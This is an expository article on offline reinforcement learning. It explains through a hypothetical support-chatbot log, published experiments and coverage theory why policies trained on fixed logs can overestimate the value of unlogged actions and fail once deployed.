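# Off-policy evaluation and distribution shift in batch reinforcement learning: why a policy trained on fixed logs can fail when deployed

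## What it means to learn a policy from a fixed log

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. A program acts, the situation changes, and the program receives a numerical reward before acting again. The aim is to find a decision rule, or policy, that collects as much reward as possible over the whole sequence. In the textbook version, the program learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. Batch reinforcement learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, instead trains the policy on a log, a fixed record of decisions that some earlier program or person made, and gathers no new experience.

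People train policies on logs when trial and error is too risky or expensive. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues, gives medicine as one example, since no clinician would let a half-trained policy treat patients. Another is goal-directed dialogue, such as a sales chatbot. Practice conversations require live people, but a firm can record the conversations its staff already have with customers. The log often comes from the system that the new policy is meant to replace, as *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out.

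A log records only what followed the actions that were taken. To improve on the policy that produced the log, a new policy must sometimes act differently, and the log may contain little or no evidence about what happens when it does. Distribution shift is the difference between the states and actions in the log and those the new policy produces. Despite this shift, off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how well the new policy would perform.

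### A support chatbot with 1,000 logged conversations

In this hypothetical example, a company has a log of 1,000 conversations between its support chatbot and its users. Each conversation starts in state A, where the user has described a problem. The chatbot either offers a fix, which ends the conversation, or asks a question, which leads to state B. In B it can offer a fix, escalate to a human colleague or offer a refund, each of which ends the conversation. The user then gives a score from -2 to 2. For each action that ends the conversation, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. Asking a question earns an immediate reward of 0.

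| State | Action | Times in the log | Mean reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ask a question | 800 | 0 | State B |
| A | Offer a fix | 200 | 0.5 | End |
| B | Offer a fix | 720 | 0.7 | End |
| B | Escalate | 80 | 0.4 | End |
| B | Offer a refund | 0 | -1 (unknown to the learner) | End |

The average score over the log is

$$\frac{200 \times 0.5 + 720 \times 0.7 + 80 \times 0.4}{1000} = 0.636.$$

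The company can do better using only logged actions. If the chatbot always asks first and then always offers a fix, it earns 0.7 on average, more than any other combination of those actions. A refund would be a mistake, perhaps because users wanted a working product and not their money back, but the learner couldn't discover this from the 1,000 conversations.

### From rewards to Q-values

A state, $s$, is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The example has two states. For a real chatbot, the state would be something like the whole transcript so far, though even that leaves out anything the user didn't type. An action, $a$, is one of the options available in a state. Taking an action leads to a reward, $r$, which is a single number, and a next state, $s'$, which occurs with a probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that the learner does not know. This arrangement is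 called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the conversation reached that state.

A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy, $\beta$, is the rule or mixture of rules that chose the actions in the log. In the example, it asks with probability 0.8 in state A. In state B, it offers a fix with probability 0.9, escalates with probability 0.1 and never offers a refund. The target policy is the new policy the company wants to train, evaluate or deploy.

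The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which here means one conversation:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The example has no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$ and the return is the user's score. A policy's value, $J(\pi)$, is the return it earns on average. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the goal as finding the policy that maximises this value.

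To compare single actions the learner needs something finer. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. For an action that ends the conversation, this is simply the mean score: 0.7 for a fix in state B. Asking a question earns nothing by itself, so all of its value lies in what comes next. The Bellman equation expresses this. The Q-value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the average Q-value of whatever the policy does in the next state:

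$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a')\Big].$$

Under the chatbot's existing behaviour, $Q^\beta(A, \text{ask}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.67$. Weighting the two opening moves by how often the chatbot makes them gives $0.8 \times 0.67 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.636$, the same figure as before.

That equation describes a policy somebody already has. To look for the best one, replace the average over next actions by the maximum:

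$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

When the maximum is restricted to logged actions, asking has a value of $\max(0.7, 0.4) = 0.7$. This is higher than the 0.5 for an immediate fix, so the resulting policy is "ask, then fix."

The learner knows neither the transition probabilities nor the true mean scores, but it can approach $Q^*$ one recorded step at a time. The Q-learning algorithm starts with some estimate for every pair of state and action. For each recorded step $(s, a, r, s')$ it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the observed reward plus the best current estimate at the next state:

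$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big).$$

Suppose all estimates start at 0, $\alpha = 0.1$, and in one logged conversation the chatbot asked a question, offered a fix and received a score of 1. If we update the last step first, the estimate for offering a fix in state B rises to 0.1. The estimate for asking in state A then rises to $0.1 \times (0 + 0.1) = 0.01$. Over hundreds of conversations, these updates pass credit for good endings back to the question that made them possible.

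The target for asking contained no user's score, only a reward of 0 and another estimate. Training one estimate on another is called bootstrapping. The maximum in the target is taken over every action available in state B, including the refund, whose estimate no logged conversation ever corrects. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) explain in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the updates continue forever and every possible transition has some chance of appearing in the data. The 1,000 conversations do not meet these conditions. Extrapolation error is the error that enters a value estimate in this way because the policy's actions are missing or rare in the log.

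### Online, off-policy and batch learning

*Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) separates two distinctions that are easy to confuse. The first is about whose decisions the data record. On-policy learning uses only data from the policy being trained, while off-policy learning can also use data from other policies. The second is about whether new data keep arriving during training. Q-learning is off-policy because its update works the same way whichever policy chose the recorded action, but in its original form it learns online, from a stream of new experience.

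If the company trained its chatbot online, it would let the current version talk to users, adjust it using those conversations, and then release the adjusted version to talk to more users. Most modern off-policy algorithms follow this loop but also store each version's conversations in a growing collection, called the replay buffer, and train on the whole collection before releasing the next version. Fujimoto and colleagues call this growing batch learning, a term from earlier work, and observe that the stored data tend to resemble what the current policy does, because its own recent versions produced them. An algorithm can therefore be called "off-policy" in this sense without being able to learn well from data that differ greatly from its current policy's behavior.

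In batch learning, the company has only its 1,000 logged conversations. The algorithm needs little change. Levine and colleagues explain that one can take ordinary Q-learning, fill the buffer with the log and set the number of newly collected steps to zero. But an online learner uses those new steps to correct its mistakes. If it overrated refunds, it would offer a few, receive scores around -1 and stop offering them. A batch learner with the same wrong estimate can't discover the error before release.

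Fresh data can improve a policy even when the log is large. Levine and colleagues cite QT-Opt, a 2018 robotic grasping system that learned an effective policy from about 500,000 logged grasp attempts and improved considerably with further training on the robots.

Levine and colleagues and the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) both prefer "offline" to "batch", because "batch" can also mean a chunk of data in a procedure that later fetches another chunk. Earlier writers distinguished "pure" from "growing" batch learning. Here, "batch learning" always means the pure form.

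In practice the two forms often alternate. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* describes a cycle in which the old controller's log trains a first policy, and that policy's log trains the next. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if a policy will keep adapting after release, training on the log should preserve its ability to explore and correct itself. They add that a policy held too tightly to logged behaviour may struggle to recover good actions later. Their point is reasonable for later releases, but it does not help the new chatbot's first users, who get a policy trained only on the log.

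### Training a policy and estimating its value

A log can be used for two separate tasks, training and evaluation. Training uses the log to produce a policy. Evaluation uses it to estimate $J(\pi)$, the average return that a given policy $\pi$ would earn if it ran. That policy can come from any source, so a company could evaluate one that an engineer wrote by hand, with no training involved. It could also train a policy and release it without evaluation, though it probably shouldn't.

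The value estimates that Q-learning produces during training are unreliable for evaluating the trained policy. The policy picks whichever action has the highest estimate, so it tends to favor actions whose estimates are too high. For example, if the learner wrongly estimated the value of a refund in state B at 1.5, the trained policy would ask and then refund, and its expected score would be estimated at 1.5 when its true value is -1.

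Testing on examples held back from training, the usual remedy in machine learning, is less helpful here than in image classification. A held-back photograph comes with a label that stays correct whatever the classifier answers. A held-back conversation comes with the score that followed the old chatbot's replies, which may not apply if a new chatbot replies differently. Levine and colleagues describe the whole problem as answering counterfactual questions about what would have happened had the chatbot done something else.

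How hard such a question is to answer depends on the policy. For the existing chatbot, the answer is the average over the whole log, 0.636. For "ask, then fix", we can average the 720 logged conversations that followed that course, which gives 0.7. This estimate relies on the example's assumption that the old chatbot chose at random between its options within each state. If it had offered fixes mainly to users with easy problems and escalated the rest, the 0.7 would partly reflect the easy problems, and a policy that offers everyone a fix would average less than that when deployed. For "ask, then refund", the log contains no matching conversations to average. Most policies of practical interest agree with the log only in part, and estimators of a policy's value are designed to use that part.

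### Three kinds of shift

A new policy can leave its log behind in its actions, in the states it reaches, or because the world has moved on.

The change in actions is the most direct. The old chatbot offered a fix in state B nine times out of ten, and "ask, then fix" does so every time. This is a mild shift towards an action with 720 examples in the log. "Ask, then refund" moves all the probability to an action with no examples. According to Levine and colleagues, the harm from this shift occurs during training. The Q-learning target uses the value of the new policy's preferred action in the next state, and if the log lacks that action, the target is unreliable.

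Different actions lead to different states. The old chatbot reached state B in 80% of conversations, and a policy that always asks reaches it in all of them. This change is harmless here because the log covers B well. In a longer dialogue, one unusual reply can draw an unusual answer from the user. The chatbot must then respond to a conversation unlike any in its log, which makes another odd reply more likely. For the standard algorithms that Levine and colleagues discuss, the shift in states does not affect training, which uses only logged states, so it appears only after deployment.

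A result from imitation learning indicates how fast errors can compound. Suppose a policy learns from a log that labels every state with the correct action, but still errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the log. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best available guarantee on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner can instead run its own policy and get correct labels for the states it reaches, the guarantee improves to $H\epsilon$. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, ignoring constants, the bounds are 4 mistakes and 0.2 mistakes. These are worst-case bounds, so a given chatbot may do far better, but they assume perfect labels, which a log of user scores does not provide.

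Shifts in actions and states come from the new policy itself and would occur even if the world never changed. But the world also changes after the log ends. A product update may bring users with new faults, and customers may grow less patient with questions or start to score more harshly. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) would reserve the term "distributional shift" for cases in which part of the process that generates the data has changed, such as the starting situations, the response to an action or the reward. Their definition excludes the gap between a log and a newly trained policy, which is what most writers on batch learning mean by the term. Batch learning methods mainly address shifts in actions and states.

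The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Redeploying the old chatbot unchanged would remove the shifts in actions and states, so its average score should return to about 0.636. If the average is well below that, over enough conversations to rule out chance, then the users or their problems have changed, and even a policy that took only well-covered actions would be relying on scores that no longer hold.

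## How value estimates go wrong on actions the log lacks

The old support chatbot never offered a refund, yet Q-learning's target for asking a question depends partly on an estimate for refunds. If the learner kept its estimates in a table, the entry for refunds would stay at its initial value. An initial value of 0 would be harmless because it is below the 0.7 for a fix, so the learner would never pick a refund. If the entry started at 1.2, the learner would prefer a refund to a fix with no evidence from the log, which would do a lot of harm.

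A real chatbot can't use a table, because almost every conversation is new. It uses a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters that takes a state and an action and outputs an estimate. Every estimate depends on the same parameters, so an update that raises the estimate for a fix usually changes the estimate for a refund too. These shared parameters are how the network can produce sensible values for conversations missing from its training data. But its estimate for a refund is a guess that training never compares with a user's score.

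Suppose the guess is 1.2. The error then spreads in four steps:

1. For each of the 800 logged questions, the update needs the value of the best next action in state B.
2. The estimates there are 0.7 for a fix, 0.4 for escalating and 1.2 for a refund, so the maximum is 1.2.
3. The target for asking becomes 0 + 1.2, and the estimate for asking in state A climbs to 1.2.
4. Asking now beats an immediate fix, at 0.5, so the trained policy asks and then offers a refund. Users give it an average score of -1.

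The old chatbot averaged 0.636. The company would have done better to leave it alone.

### Why the maximum picks out overestimates

The guess could just as easily have been too low. If the network had valued refunds at -1.8, the policy would have been "ask, then fix" and the mistake would have done no harm. An underestimate matters only when the action is actually good, and then the company only misses an improvement. Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation error need not be positive, but that taking the maximum of noisy estimates produces persistent overestimates.

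This gets worse as the number of untried actions grows. Suppose state B had ten untried actions, each truly worth 0, and the network's estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each estimate would have about an 8% chance of exceeding the 0.7 for a fix, but the chance that at least one of the ten did would be about 57%, and the highest would average about 0.77. A chatbot that composes its own replies has vastly more than ten options.

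Bootstrapping then adds up the errors from successive steps. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, call the result bootstrapping error and give a bound for it. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the distance between the estimate after $k$ rounds of updates and the optimal Q-value, and let $\delta_k(s,a)$ be the distance between that estimate and the target it was supposed to match. Then

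$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

Each round carries over the worst error at the next state, slightly discounted, and adds its own error, $\delta_k$. If every round adds 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound climbs towards 10. Kumar and colleagues expect $\delta_k$ to be large for states and actions outside the log, since training never directly reduces it there.

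### Errors that feed on themselves

In the chatbot example the error travels back one step and stops, because a refund ends the conversation. In longer tasks the estimates can grow without limit. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, trace this to a loop they call self-excitation. An update raises the estimate for a logged action. Because the network generalises, the same update also raises the estimate for the policy's preferred next action, which is part of the target. If the target rises more than the estimate, the gap between them widens and the next update is larger.

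A single logged step is enough to show the condition for this. Call the logged state and action $x$, and call the next state, together with the action the policy prefers there, $x^*$. Let $k(x^*, x)$ measure how strongly an update on $x$ moves the estimate at $x^*$. (Formally it is the inner product of the network's gradients at the two points, known as the neural tangent kernel.) With learning rate $\eta$, each update multiplies the gap between estimate and target by

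$$1 + \eta\big(\gamma\, k(x^*, x) - k(x, x)\big).$$

The gap shrinks when the bracket is negative and grows when it is positive. For example, with $k(x,x) = 1$, $k(x^*,x) = 1.2$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each update multiplies the gap by about 1.019, so the gap doubles about every 37 updates. For a whole log, the bracket becomes a matrix, and the gap grows if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is positive.

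In experiments by Yue and colleagues, a positive value reliably accompanied divergence. To predict when a run would crash, they fitted a line to the inverse of the estimates between updates 450 and 500 and calculated that it would reach zero at update 605. The network's outputs stopped being valid numbers at that point. Their theory leaves out some stabilising devices that practical systems use, such as slowly changing targets, so it is better evidence of how divergence happens than of how often it happens in real systems. They also found that LayerNorm, a standard technique for rescaling a network's internal signals, prevented divergence without holding the policy close to the log.

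*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) tested whether unlogged actions cause value estimates to diverge, using an online learner with a penalty that kept its policy near the actions in its replay buffer. The estimates diverged much less, but still somewhat. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that part of the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes, may contribute. I read this as support for the standard explanation that unlogged actions cause the divergence, though not as proof that it is complete.

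### Three causes and a formula

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to three related causes:

- **Absent data.** The log has no examples of the action, or of anything similar. Refunds are the obvious case.
- **Model bias.** The log contains the action, but too few examples to show everything that can follow it. Suppose one escalation in 500 leads to a furious complaint. There is an 85% chance that the 80 logged escalations include none, and the learner would then treat such complaints as impossible.
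- **Training mismatch.** Training samples the log uniformly, so the network fits common actions more closely than rare ones. In state B, fixes get nine times as much weight as escalations. A policy that always escalated would depend on the estimate that received less attention.

Giving rare actions more weight during training can help with the mismatch, but no weighting can supply an action that never occurs.

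For a problem with finitely many states and actions, they also derive the error exactly. Let $T$ be the real transition probabilities and $\hat T$ the frequencies in the log. For a pair that never occurs, the log-based model jumps to an artificial end state and pays a reward equal to the pair's initial estimate. Let $Q^\pi$ be the policy's real Q-value, $\hat Q^\pi$ its Q-value in the log-based model, and $\Delta = Q^\pi - \hat Q^\pi$, so that a negative $\Delta$ means an overestimate. Then

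$$\begin{aligned}\Delta(s,a) = {} & \sum_{s'} \big(T(s' \mid s,a) - \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\big)\Big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \hat Q^\pi(s',a')\Big) \\ & + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \Delta(s',a').\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the error introduced at this step because the log misrepresents what follows the action, and the second is the error inherited from later steps.

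We can apply it to "ask, then refund", treating 1.2 as the initial estimate for refunds. A real refund ends the conversation with an average score of -1, which contributes $1 \times (-1)$. The artificial end state has probability 0 in reality and 1 in the model, which contributes $(0 - 1) \times 1.2$, so $\Delta(B, \text{refund}) = -2.2$. For asking in state A, all 800 examples are accurate and the log correctly records what follows, so the first line is zero. The second line is the full -2.2. The model therefore values asking at 1.2, when its real value under this policy is -1.

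The formula also shows that for a policy's value to be free of this error whatever the rewards are, the log's frequencies must match the real probabilities for every state and action the policy reaches. If an action always has the same result in a given state, one example of each state-action pair is enough. If results vary by chance, an exact match may require infinitely many examples.

Kernel-based reinforcement learning, like neural networks, can extrapolate badly. It estimates an action's value by averaging over logged states where that action was taken. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, in which the log contains only optimal behaviour: action 1 in the first state, which earns 1, and action 0 in the second, which earns 0 and leads back to the first. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the method correctly values these at about 5.3 and 4.7. But the log has only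 one example of each action, so the method applies those values in both states. The resulting policy therefore always chooses action 1, even in the second state, where the optimal action is 0.

### The Hopper experiments

To see how much this matters in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. They used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), in which one network estimates Q-values and another learns to choose the action with the highest estimate. Hopper's actions are continuous motor commands, so no log could include them all.

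They created three kinds of log:

| Experiment | How they gathered the data | What it was meant to test |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | One agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, and they kept every step | Learning from a large, varied log |
| Concurrent | One agent trained for a million steps with less noise, while a second agent trained from the same buffer | Learning from exactly the data that worked for another agent |
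| Imitation | A fully trained agent produced a million steps | Learning from expert behaviour |

In each experiment, the agent that learned from the log performed much worse than the agent that produced the log, and the learning agent's value estimates were unstable or diverged. This happened even in the imitation experiment, where copying the expert would have been enough. The new agent soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose values its network overestimated. The expert had never taken those actions, so the log had no data to correct the estimates.

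In the concurrent experiment, the two agents used the same algorithm and the same training data. They differed only in which one controlled the robot and in their networks' random starting weights. The agent that did not control the robot did worse in every trial. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that small differences between the agents' initial policies were enough to cause serious extrapolation error.

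This happens because only the first agent's actions are added to the data. If it overrates a movement, it tries the movement, falls over, and stores the fall in the buffer. The second agent overrates different movements, but neither agent tries them, so the buffer may not contain evidence that they are overrated.

This is also why the same error can help an online learner. Suppose the company's chatbot learned online, starting with estimates of 1.2 for a refund and 0.7 for a fix and a learning rate of 0.1. It would offer refunds first. If each refund scored -1, the estimate would fall to 0.98, then 0.78, then 0.60, and after three unhappy users the chatbot would go back to offering fixes. If users had loved refunds, it would have found something better than a fix. Many online methods use this strategy on purpose, and researchers call it optimism in the face of uncertainty. In batch learning,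 no new data corrects the estimate before release, so the released chatbot gives a refund to every user who reaches state B.

### What causes the failure when values are not inflated

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari video games with a variant of the deep Q-network (DQN), which applies Q-learning to images of the screen. An "active" agent played the games, and a "passive" agent learned from the same batches in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately here also. After 100 million steps, the two agents rated different actions best in more than 75% of the states in the data, averaged over the games.

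But the passive network strongly overestimated some values in only about 12 of the 57 games, so overestimation can't fully explain the gap in performance. To test the role of bootstrapping, the researchers trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets instead of its own estimates of future value. The overestimation disappeared, but most of the performance gap remained.

In a further experiment, the researchers copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on data from the original's continued play. The copy started out as a good player and was learning from data that its own initial policy produced, but its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games. It collapsed even when they removed bootstrapping and trained the copy to predict the returns that had actually followed each action.

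Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main causes are a log with too few examples of the alternatives and a network that generalises wrongly to them, and that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but doesn't cause it. Even a modest error can make the policy fail. In the chatbot example, if the network had estimated 0.71 for refunds, no estimate would have looked inflated, but the policy would still have chosen refunds over fixes and earned -1.

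Their other tests fit this account. The passive agent did relatively better when the active agent acted more randomly and so tried more of the alternatives. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. The gap between the two agents shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it vanished at 50%. Few companies could get half their training data from new conversations, but the result at 10 to 20% suggests that even a modest supply would be valuable.

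### More data from the same policy

Collecting a bigger log may not fix these errors. Kumar and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a popular method, to train a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, on data from an expert policy. The trained policy earned negative returns while its value estimates were hugely positive, and adding more expert data did not fix either problem.

Missing actions would explain this. Ten thousand more conversations with the old chatbot would give a very precise estimate of the value of a fix but would still include no refunds. Kumar and colleagues also found that an ordinary off-policy method often did well on data from a policy that acted at random but could not handle data from a near-optimal one. For this kind of training, a log of excellent decisions can be worse than a log of poor ones because it doesn't show what happens when things go wrong,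 whereas random behaviour covers every action, including the bad ones.

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on a larger scale with Atari games in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They trained a DQN agent for 10 million steps on each of nine games, then stopped its training and had it generate 10 million new steps. In 80% of episodes it chose a random action a fifth of the time, and in the rest it almost always followed its learned policy. They used a single, fixed policy because real systems usually run one policy for a while and log what it does.

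They trained three standard methods on this log: DQN; QR-DQN, which predicts the spread of possible returns as well as their average; and Random Ensemble Mixture (REM), which trains on random blends of many value estimates. Even the best of them, QR-DQN, generally scored below the noisy policy that produced the data. When an agent's score dropped, its value estimates had often begun to diverge. A method that ruled out actions the old policy rarely took did better, but in most games it only matched a noise-free version of the old policy.

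### Why standard methods sometimes succeed

That benchmark was partly a response to much more encouraging earlier results. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) logged all the experience of DQN agents throughout training on 60 Atari games, about 50 million steps per game for each agent. They then trained new agents on these logs with no protection against extrapolation error. In the table, 100% is the score of the fully trained online DQN and 0% is the score of random play.

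| Method trained on the log | Median score over 60 games | Games in which it beat online DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Original DQN | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN with a newer optimiser (Adam) | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

Log size only partly explains why QR-DQN and REM beat a strong player on one Atari log and did badly on another. When Agarwal and colleagues kept a random 10% of the episodes, QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched online DQN on most of the five games tested. That left about 5 million steps per game, half as much data as in the benchmark where they did badly. With 1% of the episodes, performance fell drastically.

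The more important difference is that Agarwal and colleagues' log was more varied. It came from every policy that an agent passed through on its way from beginner to expert, while the benchmark's log came from one policy with some random noise. The agents' policies made many different mistakes, and because each agent was learning online, it tended to try the actions it overrated and record the results. A new agent trained on such a log is therefore more likely to find evidence against its own errors. The logged play doesn't have to be good. When Agarwal and colleagues used only the first tenth of the training history, the new agents still beat the best policy in that poorer log on most games.

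The choice of algorithm also matters. Agarwal and colleagues recreated the final-buffer experiment on three simulated robots. DDPG again did badly, but TD3, a successor that keeps two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates, clearly beat the agent that had gathered the data. Some of the failure on Hopper was therefore due to DDPG itself. But a better algorithm isn't enough by itself. Kumar and colleagues used TD3 as their baseline on a million steps from a single, partially trained policy, and their own method, designed for fixed logs, beat it by large margins.

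Another reason for caution about the optimistic results is that the agents' performance declined after a certain amount of training, and Agarwal and colleagues decided when to stop by testing the agents in the actual games. They acknowledge that in truly offline learning, researchers would have to make this decision from the log. A company that tested each version of its chatbot on live users would also be relying on more than the log.

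The support chatbot's log comes from one policy that chose between two actions in each state, so it resembles the benchmark more than the training histories. Logs from several earlier chatbots would be more useful to the company, especially if one of them had offered refunds.

### Warning signs during training

Researchers still use the explanation given in 2019. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) also start from the idea that unlogged actions lead to accumulating errors and then to overestimated values. Some effects of this process are visible before a policy is released.

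The easiest error to detect is an estimate above the largest possible return. If no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ and $\gamma$ is less than 1, no return can exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. In the Atari benchmark by Fujimoto and colleagues, rewards were at most 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so any estimate over 100 had to be wrong. The lower limit is worth checking too, since one method in that benchmark failed as its estimates diverged downwards.

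Estimates that keep climbing are suspicious even when they are below the limit. Yue and colleagues found that, with the common Adam optimiser, diverging estimates grow in proportion to training time raised to the power of the number of layers in the network. For their three-layer network, doubling the training time multiplied the estimates by about eight. They also saw the policy's actions drift to the edge of the permitted range, such as the maximum force a motor can apply, which a practitioner can plot alongside the estimates.

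Another option is to train two networks from different random starting points and compare their value estimates, which should agree where the log has plenty of data. One network might estimate 1.2 for a refund and the other -0.3, while both estimate 0.7 for a fix. Zhang and colleagues measure uncertainty as half the difference between two such estimates, which here would be 0.75 for the refund and 0 for the fix. The test can miss errors, since two networks of the same design may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

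A low training error doesn't show that the value estimates are right. In the example, the network could value a fix in state B at 0.7, escalating at 0.4, an immediate fix at 0.5 and asking at 1.2. Each value equals the average of its targets. The network fits the log as well as possible because its only wrong estimate is for an action that the log doesn't contain.

The guess of 1.2 would also pass the check on the largest possible return, because users can give scores of up to 2 and the refund ends the conversation, so the error can't compound. It is also within the normal range of the logged scores. Fixes in state B average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so if the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about 114 of the 720 were above 1.2. As an average, 1.2 is high, since the best policy using only logged actions earns 0.7, and the company should ask where the extra 0.5 comes from. But it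 can't tell from the training estimates, because every one of them could be the same if users actually gave refunds an average of 1.2. To see that the 1.2 has no evidence behind it, the company has to count how often the log contains the action its new policy prefers, which is zero times for refunds.

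## Checking how well the log covers a policy

Counting refunds checks coverage, the extent to which the log contains the states and actions that a policy would produce. Coverage depends on the policy. The same 1,000 conversations cover "ask, then fix" well but don't cover "ask, then refund" at all.

### The coverage coefficient

At a minimum, every action the target policy might take, in every state it might reach, must have some chance of appearing in the log. This is called the support condition. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, per conversation, and $d^D(s,a)$ be the same frequency in the log. The condition is that $d^D(s,a) > 0$ wherever $d^\pi(s,a) > 0$.

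A policy can meet this condition and still depend on very few examples. The coverage coefficient measures how few, using the largest ratio between the two frequencies:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, count 0/0 as 0 and any other number divided by 0 as infinite. "Ask, then fix" asks a question in every conversation, while the old chatbot asked in 80% of them, so the ratio is 1.25. It also offers a fix in state B in every conversation, while the old chatbot did so in 72% of them, so the ratio is 1.39, and the coefficient is the larger of these two ratios.

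| Policy | Coverage coefficient | Logged conversations that match it | Standard error of its average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then fix | 1.39 | 720 | 0.019 |
| Fix immediately | 5 | 200 | 0.035 |
| Ask, then escalate | 12.5 | 80 | 0.056 |
| Ask, then refund | Infinite | 0 | No estimate |

The standard errors here equal $0.5\sqrt{C_\pi/1000}$. Jiang and Xie derive a general error bound that also grows with $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$, where $n$ is the size of the log. For the same precision, a policy with a coefficient of 12.5 therefore needs nine times as much data as one with a coefficient of 1.39.

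How large a coefficient is acceptable depends on the number of logged conversations. With 1,000 conversations, the gap of 0.3 between fixing and escalating is about five standard errors, so a coefficient of 12.5 is good enough to rank the two. With 50 conversations, there would be only about four escalations, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

The coefficient can also exaggerate the possible error. A chatbot that always asks, then offers a fix 99% of the time and a refund 1% of the time, has an infinite coefficient. But scores lie between -2 and 2, so the refunds can move its average by at most 0.02 either way. Apart from sampling error, its value must be between 0.67 and 0.71. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, handle such cases by splitting a policy's behaviour into a part that the log covers and a remainder,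 and bounding the error from each.

Long conversations are harder to cover. If the state is the whole transcript, almost every state after the first few turns is unique, and the ratios for successive turns multiply. A policy that makes each of 20 replies 1.25 times as likely as the old chatbot did has a ratio of about 87 for the full conversation. Grouping transcripts into a small number of states avoids this. Jiang and Xie give the extreme example of a single state in which the old policy chose between two actions at random. A policy that always picks the first action has a coefficient of 2 however long the episode lasts, even though only about one in a million logged 20-step episodes would match its choices exactly. The lower coefficient can be trusted only if the grouping keeps everything that affects what users do next.

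### Covering one good policy or all of them

Older theory often assumed that the log covered every policy the learner might consider. The support chatbot's log doesn't meet this assumption because of refunds. If the company removed refunds from the chatbot's options, the rarest remaining action would be escalating, at 80 times per 1,000 conversations, and no policy could have a coefficient above 12.5.

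A weaker assumption is that the log covers one good policy, such as "ask, then fix". This isn't enough for ordinary Q-learning, which may choose an uncovered action because its estimated value is too high. It can be enough for a pessimistic method, which chooses by a low estimate of each action's value. For single-step decisions, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives an error bound that depends on coverage of all policies for a learner that picks the highest estimate, but only on coverage of the best policy for a pessimistic learner. The covered policy doesn't have to be the best one. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a guarantee relative to any policy with a finite coefficient, so a company whose log misses the ideal behaviour can still hope to match the best behaviour the log covers.

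### When one action can stand in for another

Frequency ratios don't account for similarity between actions. Suppose the old chatbot always wrote "Try restarting the app" and the new one would write "Please restart the app". The new wording never appears in the log, so the coefficient is infinite, though the two replies probably have the same effect.

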